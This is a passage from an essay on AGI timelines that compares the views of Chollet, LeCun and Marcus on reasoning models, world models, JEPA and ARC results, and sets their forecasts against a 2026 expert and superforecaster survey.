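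Chollet and LeCun disagree about what the system should search through. Chollet wants it to search through programs, and he counts a chain of reasoning in English as a loose kind of program, so he saw o3 as a rough version of the machine he wanted. LeCun calls searching through such chains a "very primitive form" of search, and says it takes place in the wrong space. He thinks a machine should search through continuous, abstract descriptions of the world, without using words or symbols.

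Suppose a robot has to slide a full cup of coffee across a table. A generate-and-rate system might write a hundred plans in words, such as "push slowly at the base", and pick the one with the best rating. LeCun's machine would have what he calls a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The model would describe the cup by a few quantities, such as its position, its speed and the tilt of the coffee, and would ignore the grain of the wood and the reflections. The robot could then simulate a push and, if the model predicted a spill, gradually adjust the force until it predicted the desired result. The robot would need no training on that particular cup.

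Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds on a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which is meant to learn short descriptions of scenes from video. One network, the encoder, produces the descriptions, and another, the predictor, learns to guess the next description from the current one. The two train together, so the encoder learns to drop unpredictable details. However, the encoder can drop so much that it gives every scene the same description, in which case the predictor is always right but has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse.

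If LeCun is right about the search space, reasoning models are improving at the wrong thing, and their progress gives him no reason to shorten his estimate. But he has also made the stronger claim that agents must predict the consequences of their actions and that language models "cannot do this" (Hindustan Times). Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with that claim, because in one game it wrote a program to predict the guards' patrols, and that program was a small world model in code.

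LeCun could answer that a game on a grid is still the kind of problem that suits language models. He accepts that they are strong in code, mathematics and law, where he thinks language supports the reasoning, but says they fail on noisy, continuous data such as video. That answer is reasonable, but it means that only evidence from robots would change his mind, and he has not said what a robot would have to do, or by when. He also has a financial reason to keep his position, since his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion this year on the premise that the rest of the industry is taking the wrong approach. Chollet also runs a company with a rival approach, but he shortened his estimate.

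Marcus's definition of AGI is enough to explain why the ARC results did not change his mind. He requires AGI to do what Einstein did, whereas most people can solve an unfamiliar puzzle. The o3 result is therefore very important evidence for Chollet's kind of AGI but weak evidence for Marcus's. If AGI requires the ability to adapt, the early arrival of that ability should still have brought Marcus's estimate forward a little, since a machine that can't solve a new puzzle is unlikely to come up with a new theory.

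A sceptic could also discount high ARC scores for a more technical reason. Just after OpenAI announced o3, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell looked back at the 2024 contest in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, published on aiguide. The winning systems had needed many artificial variations of each puzzle and large numbers of candidate answers, which went against the idea that an intelligent system should get by with few examples and little computing. She suggested that one might call the results the "bitter lesson of ARC", after Sutton's essay. Chollet knew all this and had said some of it himself, but he gave more weight to the fact that a machine could now adapt at all.

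Of the three sceptics, Chollet was the one o3 was most likely to persuade, because it had the ability he considered hardest to build, worked roughly as he thought such a machine should, and demonstrated that ability on ARC, his own test. LeCun was waiting for a different ability and preferred a different kind of machine. Marcus had set his tests for 2027 and 2029, so he will soon have to account for the results, whatever he thinks of ARC.

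### The median expert's 2050

The estimates in the table come from famous people who talk about AGI in public. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert estimate for the arrival of AGI was 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

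Chollet's date of about 2030 is twenty years earlier than the experts' date of 2050. Part of the difference comes from the institute's demanding definition of AGI, which had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Chollet's kind of AGI might still need years of training to meet that standard. The experts' date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they considered 80% likely. The survey therefore implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% only after that.

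The constant yearly chance that turned Chollet's five years into 12.9% a year also allows a comparison with the panel. The panel's 40% chance over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 works out at about 2.1% a year. That rate gives 79% by 2100, close to the panel's 80%, and an even chance in the late 2050s. Chollet's yearly chance is therefore about six times the panel's, although the calculation is rough because it combines two medians that may belong to different experts.

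A large part of the gap must come from different opinions about the pace of progress, not just from different definitions. In May Hassabis expected a system by about 2030 that matches the greatest human minds, which is harder than beating a good professional. Neither side has an impressive forecasting record. Chollet overestimated how long a strong result on ARC would take. The institute has said that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Its survey also closed before Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September.

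Most of these sceptics expect AGI sooner than the panel's median expert does. Karpathy's decade ends in 2035, and Patel gives even odds of AGI by 2032. Marcus said he agreed with a range that ends in 2036, though it is unclear what he meant by that, and all but the last few years of Hofstadter's range fall before 2040. Only LeCun's estimate of "probably much more" than ten years leaves room for 2050, and even he has denied that AGI is decades away. They became known as sceptics because they disputed executives' promises of AGI in two or three years.
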